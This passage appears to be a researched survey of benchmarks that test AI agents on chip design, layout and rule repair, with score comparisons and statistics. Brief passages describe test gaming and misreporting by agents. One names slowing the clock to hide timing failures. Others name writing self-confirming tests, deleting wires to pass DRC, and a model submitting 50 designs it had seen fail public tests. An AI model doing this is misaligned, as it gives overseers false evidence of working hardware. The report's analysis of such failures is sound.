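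One of the ten programs is BERT-Tiny, a small neural network that classifies sentences. It takes 6.1 billion clock cycles on the processor alone. The agent gets the C code, instructions and a template for an accelerator. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, so a matrix multiplier is the natural accelerator to build.

The agent describes the accelerator in SystemC, a C++ library for modelling hardware. A high-level synthesis tool turns this description into RTL, and a simulation checks that the accelerator calculates correctly. The agent also has to change the C program so that it sends data to the accelerator, and add the accelerator to the system's configuration file. Then the FPGA runs the new system. The grader compares the output with the original program's, allowing for small rounding differences, and counts the processor's clock cycles.

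Claude Opus 4.6 built a small multiplier and had the software cut the matrices into pieces that fit. Sending the pieces back and forth takes time, but the program still ran 5.18 times as fast as the original, in about 1.2 billion cycles. GPT-5.4's system worked and used almost as much extra hardware, but it gave no speedup. Kimi K2.5 tried to build separate units for three different operations and failed, with many syntax errors.

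All the models ran in a harness named mini-swe-agent. The table shows the speed-ups for the two best ones.

| Program | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyCLIP, text part | 7.44× | 16.22× |
| TinyCLIP, image part | Failed | 11.02× |
| MiniLM | 9.69× | Failed |
| BERT-Tiny | 5.18× | 1.00× |
| MiniDeiT | 3.59× | 3.72× |
| EfficientViT | 3.03× | Failed |
| NightVision | 1.08× | Failed |
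| Autoencoder | 1.01× | 1.00× |
| MobileNetV4 | Failed | Failed |
| WAMI | Failed | Failed |

Tsai and colleagues report that only these two of the five models produced valid systems. Their detailed results also list one success each for MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both systems had a speed-up of 1.00 and used no extra hardware. The models apparently returned a working system without an accelerator. GPT-5.4's result for the autoencoder looks the same. If we count only systems that made the program at least 5% faster, Opus 4.6 succeeded on six programs and GPT-5.4 on three.

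The average speed-up was 2.32 for Opus 4.6 and 1.92 for GPT-5.4, but these averages count each failure as a speed-up of 1. Among the designs that worked, GPT-5.4's were slightly faster, with an average speed-up of about 3.7 compared with 3.3 for Opus 4.6. These figures matter more than the overall averages to someone who can run both models and keep the better design.

An accelerator can speed up a program only as far as the rest of the program allows. If it takes over a share p of the running time and does that part s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

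S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Even if the accelerator took no time, S would be only 1 / (1 − p). GPT-5.4 reached 16.22 on TinyCLIP, so it must have moved at least 94% of the program's running time off the processor. The formula also explains how a clever design can bring almost no speedup. For the autoencoder, Opus 4.6 combined two operations in one accelerator and left a third to the processor. Tsai and colleagues praise this as a good division of the work, but it made the program only 1% faster.

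The agents left most of the FPGA unused, although the prompt told them to make the program as fast as the chip allowed. The basic system takes up 13% of the FPGA, and the largest accelerator added 23.7%, so about 63% remained free. Nearly all the working systems had just one accelerator, usually a matrix multiplier. More hardware might have helped, but the 63% is an average over logic, memory blocks and multiplier blocks, so a design can run out of one of these while the others are nearly empty.

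Many failures came from the connections between parts. Gemini often did not update the number that identifies a new device, and GPT-5.4 made mistakes in moving data to and from memory. Opus 4.6 usually got further but failed at the end, when the program hung or gave wrong numbers. These are all ordinary integration bugs, and a model might well fix them if it got a clear error message.

### From a specification to a layout

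An agent building an FPGA prototype doesn't have to lay out a chip. *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, about a project by the chip-design startup Verkor, quotes a specification that includes chip layout. The specification is for a processor core that follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The core should run at about 1.6 GHz, take no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average, and score as high as possible on CoreMark, a common test of processor speed.

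The agent first writes the RTL and checks it by running the same program on the RTL and on Spike, a RISC-V instruction simulator. If an addition leaves 7 in a register in the RTL and 8 in Spike, the test has found a bug and the instruction that causes it. Spike shows what each instruction should do but not how many clock cycles a particular core needs for it, so the agent has to count them in its own simulation.

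The agent then uses OpenROAD, an open-source set of tools, for synthesis, placement and routing. At 1.6 GHz, a clock cycle lasts 625 picoseconds. In the specification, input signals arrive 70% of the way through the cycle, which leaves 187.5 picoseconds for any logic between an input and the next register. Inside the core, a path that takes 650 picoseconds fails at 1.6 GHz but passes at 1.5 GHz, where the cycle lasts 667 picoseconds.

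The agent can fix such a path by splitting it into two steps, but the extra step may make some instructions wait longer. Suppose the change raises the clock from 1.5 to 1.6 GHz and the average from 1.40 to 1.55 cycles per instruction. The core then executes 1.03 billion instructions a second instead of 1.07 billion, and it exceeds the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction. An agent that looked only at the timing report would count the change as an improvement.

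The finished core reached 1.5 GHz. The customer's instruction was to "aim for" 1.6 GHz, so whether the core passes depends on how strictly the customer meant that. The output is a GDSII layout, but no factory could make it, because the specification calls for ASAP7. Universities use this set of design rules for research, and the 7-nanometre process it describes is imaginary.

The agent in this project also wrote its own tests, which is risky even with a good simulator to compare against. Wang points out that an assistant can misread a specification and then write tests that confirm the same misreading. An agent that controls the constraints could also remove a timing problem by slowing the clock instead of improving the design. A benchmark therefore has to keep the tests and the clock speed out of the agent's control.

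The benchmark from ChipAgents and Nvidia covers even more of the design process. It is very probably Build-A-Chip-Bench, since *AIChipBench* cites ChipAgents' announcement of a benchmark with that name and the subtitle "From workload specification to GDS". A workload is the computing job a chip has to do, such as running a particular neural network. So the agent has to decide what kind of chip would do the job well, as in HSCO-Bench, and then carry the design through to a layout, as in Verkor's project.

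Claude Fable 5.1 powered the agent that scored 16.6%. That score doesn't necessarily mean that one chip in six worked. According to *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, a report on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, ChipAgents' chief executive said the benchmark is harder than existing ones because it covers the complete design process. He declined to say whether Nvidia is an investor in ChipAgents or a customer. ChipAgents sells a specialised tool, so it also has an interest in general-purpose models scoring low.

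Independent evidence is consistent with this, though. In November 2026, Wong reported that when six agents had to take a specification to a physical layout, only 25.0% of the final digital designs qualified. The 396 runs covered 24 digital and nine analog tasks, which works out to two runs per agent on each task, so about 72 of 288 digital designs qualified.

Some agents had a valid design and then lost it while trying to improve it. This should be among the easiest failures to prevent, because a harness could save every version that passes the checks and submit the best one at the end. Other failures are harder to fix by changing the harness, such as when an agent doesn't foresee how a change to the RTL will affect the layout.

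### Which of these scores are out of date?

GPT-4o's 63% on VerilogEval is now only of historical interest. The CVDP scores are also old, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are many generations behind current models. ChipBench gives some idea of how fast scores can rise. On ChipBench's writing tasks, GPT-4o passed 10.4%, GPT-5 24.8% and GPT-5.2 26.3%. All three models are older than GPT-5.4, which Tsai and colleagues tested in May 2026.

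Newer models have also been used in commercial chip design. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. It also described work with AMD and the design of a RISC-V core from a specification. Optimising a circuit that engineers have already designed is a much narrower job than designing a chip starting from a workload, but the Jalapeño circuits were manufactured, which none of the benchmarks require.

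On July 21, 2026, the Silicon Integration Initiative (Si2), a non-profit association of about 70 companies, launched LBC-bench, a leaderboard where researchers can keep CVDP scores current. Berke (2026) says in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* that anyone can submit results for a model or agent, and that badges mark independently verified entries. The data and evaluation process are open, so a chip company can rerun a test itself before trusting a vendor's score.

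Leaderboard readers should still check which version of CVDP an entry used and whether the model could run a simulator. Answering a single prompt is quite a different task from designing a circuit with twenty simulation runs, even when the specification is the same.

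## How well do models produce chip layouts?

The best models can now usually draw a working layout for a small circuit that someone else has designed. In November 2026, they averaged about 80 points out of 100 on public tasks of this kind and 67 on private ones. There is weaker evidence that they can fix the rule violations that automatic tools leave behind, or make a digital chip fast, small and power-efficient at the same time.

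A chip designer places parts and routes wires between them, as on a circuit board. But the parts can be individual transistors, and the wires are so thin that their electrical properties often determine how well the circuit works.

### What a wire does to a circuit

A wire in a schematic is a perfect connection. A real one has resistance, because it is a thin strip of metal, and capacitance, because it lies close to other metal. The transistor at one end has to charge all that capacitance before the voltage at the other end changes. Engineers often estimate the delay as

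delay ≈ R_d (C_w + C_L) + R_w (C_w / 2 + C_L),

where R_d is the resistance of the driving transistor, R_w and C_w are the wire's resistance and capacitance, and C_L is the capacitance of the input at the far end.

Wire length can change the delay even when the netlist stays the same. Suppose R_d is 1,000 ohms and C_L is 5 femtofarads (fF, billionths of a microfarad). Without a wire, the delay is 5 picoseconds. A wire 0.2 mm long might add 200 ohms and 40 fF, which raises the delay to 50 picoseconds. If the wire is ten times as long, the delay is 815 picoseconds, which is longer than a clock cycle at 1.5 GHz.

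Tools for digital chips estimate these delays and break up long wires with extra gates. Designers of analog circuits and memories still do most of their layout by hand, which often takes months, according to *ParasGB* (2026). If the circuit performs poorly in simulation after layout, they may have to go back to the schematic.

*PANDA* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an amplifier that met its bandwidth target before layout but missed it once the simulation included the wiring. The system uses a language model to plan the work and conventional programs to size, place and route the transistors. The target was above 8 MHz, and the bandwidth fell from 10.84 MHz to 4.19 MHz. If added capacitance explains the whole drop, the wiring multiplied the capacitance that limits the amplifier's bandwidth by about 2.6. The gain fell only from 79 to 76 decibels and still met its target. DRC and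 LVS would not reveal the lost bandwidth, because neither measures speed.

Capacitance between neighbouring wires can also let one signal disturb another or change ratios that a circuit depends on. Many analog-to-digital converters compare their input with voltages from a row of capacitors, each twice as large as the last. In an 11-bit converter whose smallest capacitor is 1 fF, the largest is 1,024 fF. A stray 1 fF across the largest adds only 0.1% to its capacitance, but it shifts some readings by about one step.

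### A fixed circuit and a free layout

ICLayout-Bench, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether agents can keep these effects small. It has 165 tasks, 92 public and 73 private, across 13 manufacturing processes from 3 to 180 nanometres. The public circuits come from open repositories, and 58 of them are amplifiers. The private circuits come from designs already released for manufacture (a step called tapeout) and include more logic and clock circuits.

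Each task supplies a complete netlist of transistors. The agent may not change the transistors' types, dimensions or connections, but it chooses where to put them and how to route the wires. It can also split a transistor into parallel "fingers", for example drawing one that is 20 micrometres wide as five fingers of 4 micrometres each. Neighbouring transistors can share a strip of silicon where they connect to the same net, which saves area and usually reduces capacitance.

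The agent can run all the task's checks while it works and get back error reports and raw measurements. It then freezes a GDSII file, which a separate grader checks outside the agent's workspace. The grader first confirms that the layout has the right name and ports and meets the physical limits. It then runs DRC and LVS, extracts the wiring's parasitics and simulates the circuit with them to test whether it still functions. For example, a memory cell must keep its stored value.

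The agent can run all the tests before submitting. This is less risky than it would be if the agent could write arbitrary code to satisfy them, because it can only rearrange a fixed circuit. It could still tune the layout to the particular loads and temperatures in the tests.

### Why one strength can't make up for a weakness

A layout that passes all the physical and functional checks gets a score of

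S = 100 G ∏ cⱼ^wⱼ.

G is 1 for a valid layout and 0 for any other. Each cⱼ is the credit for one objective, such as bandwidth or area, and wⱼ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and no credit can exceed 1. The credit for area, for instance, is the target area divided by the actual area, or 1 if the layout is smaller than the target. When the grader tests an objective under several conditions, only the worst result counts.

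The table applies the formula to an invented amplifier with two equally weighted objectives: a bandwidth of at least 8 MHz and an area of at most 240 square micrometres (µm²). For simplicity, the bandwidth credit is the measured bandwidth divided by the target.

| Layout | Bandwidth | Area | Credits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both targets | 8 MHz | 240 µm² | 1 and 1 | 100 |
| Slightly misses both | 7.2 MHz | 264 µm² | 0.9 and 0.91 | 90.5 |
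| Half the bandwidth, half the area | 4 MHz | 120 µm² | 0.5 and 1 | 70.7 |
| A tenth of the bandwidth, half the area | 0.8 MHz | 120 µm² | 0.1 and 1 | 31.6 |
| Excellent, but two wires are too close | 16 MHz | 120 µm² | Not counted | 0 |

Without the cap, the third layout would get a credit of 2 for its area. Its score would then be 100 × √(0.5 × 2) = 100, which is perfect, even though the amplifier has half the required bandwidth. Multiplying the credits also lowers the score for a severe weakness more than averaging them would. The fourth layout would score 55 with a simple average.

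A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of a layout is right. A score of 100 may be impossible on some tasks, because where Li and colleagues had no engineering target, they used the circuit's performance before layout, which includes no wiring.

### What the agents scored

Li and colleagues tested seven models on 21 public and 19 private tasks, with time limits of 1 to 12 hours per task. Each model ran in its developer's own harness, such as Codex for OpenAI's models. Counting different reasoning effort settings separately, they tested 22 configurations.

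| | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean score | 4.22 | 1.43 |
| Highest mean score | 80.26 | 67.01 |
| Best configuration | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort |

These averages include zeros for invalid or missing layouts. Since no layout can score above 100, Astra must have produced valid layouts for at least 17 of the 21 public tasks, and Sol for at least 13 of the 19 private tasks.

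The private tasks may be harder because they include more advanced processes and commercial tools. The models may also have seen layouts of some public circuits in training. The averages don't show how much each of these matters, but a chip company's results would probably be closer to those on the private tasks.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Astra's public average fell from 80.26 at medium effort to 77.23 at high effort. The difference adds up to about 64 points over 21 tasks, so a single failed layout could account for it.

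On the private tasks at high effort, Astra and Sol were almost tied, at 66.92 and 67.01. But Astra cost $28.19 per task and Sol $7.19, even though Sol wrote more tokens per task (about 145,000, against Astra's 98,000). For these two models, most of the cost came from input that the developer's servers had already stored, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. These costs exclude computing and licences for the design tools.

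### Seven layouts of one amplifier

In one public task, the agent has an hour to lay out an amplifier with five main transistors, plus others that set its current or serve as dummies at the edges. Area counts for 25% of the score, and electrical properties such as bandwidth, settling time and immunity to noise from the surrounding silicon make up the rest.

At high effort, five of the seven models produced valid layouts, with scores from 69.94 to 95.54. GLM-5.3 Flash failed DRC and LVS. GPT-6 Luna passed both but failed at extraction, so a benchmark that stopped at LVS would have accepted its layout.

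Astra drew the smaller of the two best layouts, at 226 µm² compared with Sol's 239 µm². Both were below the 240 µm² target and got full credit for area. Sol scored higher, 95.54 to 94.11, because its layout performed better electrically. For example, a standard disturbance in the silicon moved the output by 0.72 microvolts in Sol's layout and 2.61 microvolts in Astra's.

A third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, traded area for a smaller disturbance by adding strips of contacts that tie the silicon to a fixed voltage. The strips increased the area by 6% but reduced the worst disturbance from 1,310 microvolts to 37. A disturbance of 10 microvolts earns half credit. If the target is zero, Li and colleagues' formulas make the credit 10 / (10 + x), where x is the disturbance in microvolts. In that case, the smaller disturbance raised Terra's score by about 18%, even though this objective has a weight of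 only 5%, while the larger area lowered it by about 1.5%. Terra later made up for the extra area by packing the layout more tightly.

An experienced designer would recognise these as ordinary improvements. But the test uses a simplified model of the silicon and leaves out random differences between transistors, which can ruin an amplifier that depends on matched pairs.

### When the agent can change the circuit too

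When wiring slows a circuit, an engineer can also enlarge a transistor, but ICLayout-Bench does not allow this. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, let agents resize transistors. The agents started from written specifications, sometimes with a reference design or a behavioural model, and produced four kinds of analog and mixed-signal circuit on an open 130-nanometre process. The layouts passed DRC and LVS and met their targets in simulations that included the wiring.

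The most common problem was coupling from wires into sensitive parts of the circuit. In one converter, GPT-6 in Codex traced a loss of accuracy to digital output lines that disturbed an amplifier, and moved the lines. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced an 11-bit converter from a reference design in 18.9 hours without human intervention. When it designed the converter without the reference, its layouts took up 1.6 to 2.8 times as much area.

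The agents also wasted space when they had no area limit. After GPT-6.1 Sol received one, its clock generator shrank from 1.50 to 0.279 square millimetres. These are successful demonstrations by an experienced designer, and they don't include a pass rate. An unsupervised agent laid out a 13-bit converter in under half an hour, but the converter missed its target once the simulation included the wiring.

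Companies may not be able to use the strongest models for this work, because confidentiality agreements prevent them from sending a factory's design files to a cloud service. Yoshioka therefore also used a commercial 65-nanometre process to test models that can run locally. Kimi K3 passed five of six tasks and MiniMax M3 passed two.

### Knowing the answer but not the command

To lay out a digital chip's million gates, an engineer writes scripts that tell a program how to place and route them, then reads the reports and adjusts the scripts. *PDAGENT-BENCH*, first published in June 2026, tests this work with 133 questions and analysis tasks, 210 scripts and ten complete layouts.

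GPT-5.5 scored 80.4% on basic questions about physical design, but on scripts for two leading commercial programs it passed only 45.5% and 42.2% on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.4% on the questions and 34.1% and 36.7% on the scripts.

Most of the failed scripts were close to correct. GPT-5.5 got 52 of the 90 scripts for one program wrong, but in 48 of those 52 it picked the right commands and made mistakes in the details. In one script, it wrote `-ignore_routing_blockage`, an option that doesn't exist, instead of `-no_routing_blkg`. Public training data contains few scripts for expensive commercial tools, so the models probably had to guess such details.

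An agent that could run the script would see an error message and might correct the option, so these scores understate what it could do with access to the tool. But access wasn't enough for GPT-5 mini, a weaker model. It failed early in the ten complete layouts, and even when it could search the manuals, it seldom got past the first two stages.

GPT-5 mini did much better in a harness with a library of scripts and advice from senior engineers. It took all ten designs to the end of the flow on a 28-nanometre process. Six had no rule violations and met their timing targets. Three larger designs had between 19 and 125 violations left, and the tenth, a small serial-port controller, missed its timing target by 0.09 nanoseconds. These results reflect the work of the engineers who wrote the library as much as the model's ability. The evaluation leaves out LVS, so it doesn't prove that the six clean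 layouts match their circuits.

### Repairing what the tools leave behind

Conventional programs can also fix rule violations, but rarely all of them. On five digital designs, a commercial program's repair function reduced violations from 34 to 22 in the smallest design and from 9,395 to 2,750 in the largest. Engineers have to fix the rest. Liu and colleagues built PostEDA-Bench to test whether agents can fix these remaining violations, and whether they can then improve a chip's speed, power and area. All 145 tasks use ASAP7, the imaginary research process that Verkor's agent also used.

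In the 70 repair tasks, the agent gets a layout and a list of violations with their coordinates. It can inspect the shapes, add or change them, move cells and run DRC again, for a total of eight actions. If two wires are 18 nanometres apart and the rule requires 20, moving one wire 2 nanometres away fixes that gap but may bring the wire too close to its neighbour on the other side.

The researchers planted some of the violations, and others were left over from real runs of the design tools. The table gives success rates from the October 2026 version, in which each model ran five times in a simple harness called ReAct.

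| Model | Planted violations | Leftover violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.00% | 54.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.50% | 36.66% |
| GPT-5 | 84.50% | 31.33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.00% | 27.99% |

The leftover violations are harder because a good repair often takes several coordinated edits. On a group of these, Opus 5 succeeded only 36% of the time. Pictures of the layout raised GPT-5's success rate by 9.5 percentage points on planted violations and 7.3 on leftover ones, though the second gain could be due to chance.

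An agent could also remove a violation by deleting the wire, which would satisfy DRC but break the circuit. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing the connections before and after 648 successful repairs by the other three models in the table, and found no changes. They didn't report the same check for Opus 5.

The tasks are still small. *EvoDRC* (2026), which describes another repair system, notes that the designs in PostEDA-Bench have at most 14 violations, while those in a competing benchmark have up to 765.

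In the other 75 tasks, the agent has to improve a chip by changing its RTL, its constraints or the settings of the place-and-route program. A faster clock often needs larger gates, which take up more area and use more power. When the target covered only one of speed, area and power, Gemma 4, an open model small enough to run on a company's own computers, did best with 64.56%. When the agent had to balance two or three of them, no configuration exceeded 20%. The targets were achievable, since Liu and colleagues chose them from results they had already obtained by trying many settings.

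Opus 5 met only 2% of the combined targets, but the limit of 16 actions may explain much of that. On average, it used 14 actions per task to read files and ran the design program only 1.33 times. Qwen3.5-122B met 20% in a harness with a conventional optimisation program, which tried 18 designs per task, and 4% in ReAct. Predicting how dozens of settings will interact is difficult for anyone, so it makes sense to let a model choose which settings to vary and leave the search to an optimiser.

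### A ring of pads

Models may already be useful for designing the ring of metal pads around the edge of many chips, a narrow and tedious part of chip layout. Thin wires connect these pads to the package. The designer has to put the pads in order, choose the right type for each signal, separate the power supplies and add protection against static electricity. This work may take a novice a day or two.

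In *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent*, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested an agent on 30 I/O rings adapted from ten real projects. The agent starts from a list of pins and produces a schematic and a layout. The language model only writes a structured description of the ring, and an ordinary program calculates the coordinates and draws it. With DeepSeek-V3, 23 of the 30 rings passed both DRC and LVS, in about five minutes each. All ten simple rings and all ten of standard complexity passed, but only three of the ten hard ones did. The hard rings had features such as double rows of pads. Without the agent's harness, GPT-4o produced no valid rings.

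The researchers also used the agent for a real 28-nanometre chip. Two engineers designed the core, and the agent generated the ring of 48 pads. When the engineers changed the order of the pins late in the project, the agent redrew the ring within minutes. The manufactured chip worked. This is only one chip, but together with the 20 successes on simpler rings, it is good evidence that an agent can take over the design of routine pad rings if an engineer reviews them. The models are also very old, so current ones may well do better on the hard cases.

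## How much of a score belongs to the model?

A benchmark score depends on the model, its harness, its settings, its limits, the choice of tasks and some luck. The other factors can matter more than the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 routed 34.3% of PCBWorld's small boards without an error when it chose every move, and 92.9% of the same boards when it only revised plans in PCBRouteAgent. That difference is about twice the gap between the best and worst language models in the original PCBWorld tests.

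### Harness, effort and limits

A model's score can depend on its harness in other fields too. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Keeping earlier reasoning probably matters in hardware design too, since an agent that forgets why it moved a power track may well move it back.

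Giving every model the same harness doesn't fully solve the problem, because the harness may suit some models better than others. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that on programming tasks, models explored, searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their developers' own harnesses as in a generic one, and scored noticeably higher. But if each model runs in its developer's harness, the comparison also measures the developer's skill at building harnesses, which makes it less useful to someone who wants to know which model understands circuits better than to someone choosing a product.

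Reasoning effort can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) lists scores of 27.6% at low effort, 61.3% at medium, 65.1% at high and 67.1% at extra-high. Most of the gain came from moving from low to medium. In ICLayout-Bench, more effort didn't reliably help. On Snorkel AI's coding leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 29 of 196 checkpoints at medium effort and 32 at extra-high, which cost about three times as much. The two runs also used different versions of Codex, so the difference may not be due to effort alone.

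Limits on time, tool calls and tokens matter most on hard tasks. In *AIChipBench*, agents write RTL for accelerators that run small language models. In one study, four agents adapted a small accelerator that had to stay correct for between 1 and 16 steps of text generation. For 16 steps, they succeeded in 39.9% of attempts under the normal limits and 58.7% when all the limits were 50% higher. For a single step, raising the limits made no real difference (87.5% under the normal limits and 85.8% under the higher ones).

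The higher limits also changed the order. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 193 accepted designs to 178 under the normal limits, out of 288 attempts each. Astra led 220 to 215 under the higher ones, but a lead of five designs could easily be luck.

### What does "plus or minus 10" mean?

In September 2026, EEBench's developers reported 42.3 ± 10.1 for GPT-5.5 and 39.4 ± 8.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is 2.9 points. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of the gap is

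√(10.1² + 8.7²) ≈ 13.3 points,

or more than four times the gap itself.

How strong a conclusion this allows depends on what the ± stands for. The developers call it the variance, but a variance would be in squared points, so they probably mean something else. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. It could also be the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent scores, or a 95% confidence interval, which extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Even a single organisation may use different conventions. Epoch AI shows one standard error in the main charts for benchmarks it runs itself, but uses 90% confidence intervals on its leaderboard for the game Earthborne Rangers.

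The ± is probably a standard error or a confidence interval, rather than the standard deviation of individual scores. Some EEBench attempts fail completely and others are excellent, so the standard deviation is probably around 30 points, not 10. With 13 tasks, that gives a standard error of 30 / √13, or about 8.3, which is close to the published figures.

The 2.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that Sol is worse, under either reading of the uncertainty figures. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 83% of the time if the figures are standard errors, and 67% of the time if they are 95% intervals.

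GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3 ± 10, 27 points more than GPT-5.5. The chance of seeing such a gap between equally good models depends a lot on what the ± figures mean. It is about 6% if they are standard errors, but about 1 in 5,000 if they are 95% intervals.

### More runs or more tasks?

Scores vary because some tasks are harder than others and because the same model does better on some runs than on others. If a benchmark has T tasks and runs each one R times, the standard error of the average is roughly

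SE = √(σ_task² / T + σ_run² / (T R)),

where σ_task is the standard deviation of the model's true average between tasks, and σ_run is the standard deviation between runs of one task. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. The table assumes that σ_task is 25 points and σ_run is 20.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 8.9 |
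| 13 | 5 | 65 | 7.4 |
| 13 | 100 | 1,300 | 7.0 |
| 65 | 1 | 65 | 4.0 |

With 13 tasks, more runs can't bring the error below 6.9 points, because the benchmark's makers might have happened to choose tasks that suit the model. Running 65 tasks once each would give a much smaller error than running 13 tasks five times each. Someone who cares only about these 13 tasks can ignore the first term, which covers the choice of tasks, and then five runs of each task give an error of 2.5 points.

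Repeated runs are still useful for measuring reliability. When *AIChipBench* gave agents three attempts at the same problem, the outcomes differed in 26 of 64 cases. Rerunning a task also takes only computing time, without the expert time needed to write a new one.

Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of the noise, because a hard task usually lowers both scores. Suppose that EEBench's figures are standard errors and that the errors of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have a correlation of 0.8. The uncertainty of the gap between their scores falls from 13.3 to 6.1 points, which is still twice the gap itself.

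This kind of comparison works best when the benchmark publishes results for every task. In the main part of *AIChipBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 472 problems. Both succeeded or both failed on 304 of them, so those problems don't help show which model is better. Of the other 168, Sol alone solved 111 and Astra alone solved 57. If the models were equally good, we would expect each to solve about 84, with a standard deviation of 6.5, so Sol's 111 is very unlikely to be luck.

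Even with 472 problems, the benchmark can miss small differences between agents. The researchers calculate that it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points between two agents. The problems are also variants of only 12 tasks, so they provide much less evidence about other kinds of circuit than 472 unrelated designs would.

### Why did Astra win one benchmark and lose another?

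*AIChipBench* ranks Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol well above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. EEBench clearly reverses the order of Astra and Sol. It ranked Astra first and Opus 5 close behind in September, with Sol far below them. The reversal isn't clear for the other two models, because Opus 5 is a different model from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1's EEBench results ranged from excellent to complete failure.

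The overall *AIChipBench* score multiplies the success rate for building a correct accelerator by the success rate for making a correct one at least 5% faster while using at most 2% more logic.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 25.0 | 24.5 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| Building, success rate | 52.2% | 62.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| Speeding up, success rate | 47.9% | 39.3% | 32.0% | 28.9% |
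| Average of the two rates | 50.1% | 50.8% | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| Speed-up attempts stopped by a limit | 38 of 384 | 86 of 384 | 140 of 384 | 113 of 384 |
| Success rate in the other speed-up attempts | 53% | 51% | 50% | 41% |

Chance does not explain the reversal well. Astra led by 29.9 points in EEBench. If the models were equally good, a lead that large would occur about 2% of the time, even if the published uncertainties are standard errors. Sol led by 7.7 points in *AIChipBench*, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 12.0.

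Sol beats Astra on both rates, so weighting doesn't explain its lead over Astra either. Weighting does determine whether Fable 5.1 or Sol comes first, since Fable leads when the two rates are multiplied and Sol leads when they are averaged.

The limits explain much more. Astra ran into one in 36% of its attempts to speed up a design, compared with 22% for Sol, and every attempt that hit a limit counted as a failure. In attempts that ended before a limit, the two models were about equally successful. This suggests that Astra was mainly slower or less economical, not worse at optimising circuits. It doesn't prove that Astra would catch up with more time, because the attempts that ended before a limit may have been easier on average.

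This doesn't explain Sol's lead in building accelerators, where the two models submitted about the same number of designs. The grader accepted 79% of Sol's and 67% of Astra's. Much of the difference comes from a single task, in which agents had to build an accelerator for the model Gemma 3 4B with little starting code. Sol succeeded on 31 of 64 attempts and Astra on 9, a difference of 22 designs out of Sol's lead of 54.

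Task choice can reverse the order of the models even within *AIChipBench*. In the same harness, Sol was the best at one set of accelerator tasks and the worst at another. It came last in the study that varied the limits and the number of steps, with 385 of 864 designs accepted to Astra's 422. At 16 steps, the grader rejected 63 of Sol's designs, including 50 that Sol had submitted even though it had seen them fail public tests.

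The harness may also have lowered Astra's score. *AIChipBench* ran all four models at medium effort in MathCode, which its makers describe as a mathematical coding agent. If MathCode drops a model's hidden reasoning between tool calls, Astra would lose the advantage it had in the adapted harness for ARC-AGI-3.

The two benchmarks may have tested different versions of Sol, since developers can update a model without changing its public name. The identifier in *AIChipBench* ends in 20261015, which looks like the date 15 October 2026, while EEBench's score came out in September.

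Different skills are probably still part of the explanation. Choosing a capacitor for a power supply has little in common with writing thousands of lines of RTL, and a model can get better at one without improving at the other. To find out how much this matters, someone could run dated versions of Astra and Sol on both benchmarks with the same harness and generous limits.

### When the answers are public

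The public boards behind *EDA Bench* may be in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, or the model may find them on the web during the test.

Memorised answers can raise a low score considerably. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and solves each of the other tasks with probability p, its expected score is m + (1 − m) p. A model that can solve 5% of tasks without memorisation, but has memorised the answers for seven of 35 boards, would score 24%. Memorisation can't have helped much in May 2026, when the best score was 4.58%. But if a new model scored 40%, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from skill.

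Private tasks are the most direct remedy, and ICLayout-Bench uses them for almost half of its circuits. However, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The tasks also become less private with use, because testing a model in the cloud means sending them to its developer.

Another option is to change the numbers. *Engineering Bench*, a small project on mechanical parts, generates its tasks from a random seed and states that there is therefore "nothing to memorize", but a model can still memorise a method. If the hold-up task in EEBench asked for 35 milliseconds at 80 milliamps instead of 20 milliseconds at 50 milliamps, a memorised answer of 588 µF would fail, but a memorised formula would correctly give about 1,650 µF. This isn't a problem, because knowing the formula is a real skill. Memorising a whole circuit board is a bigger problem, because its layout would often still work after a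 few resistor values changed.

*AIChipBench* uses new weights and inputs in its hidden tests. To check that this works, *AIChipBench* planted a design that stored the answers to the public tests. The design passed all the public tests and failed the hidden ones. The grader has to calculate a correct answer for every new version of the tests. Some versions may be harder than others, so all models should get the same ones.

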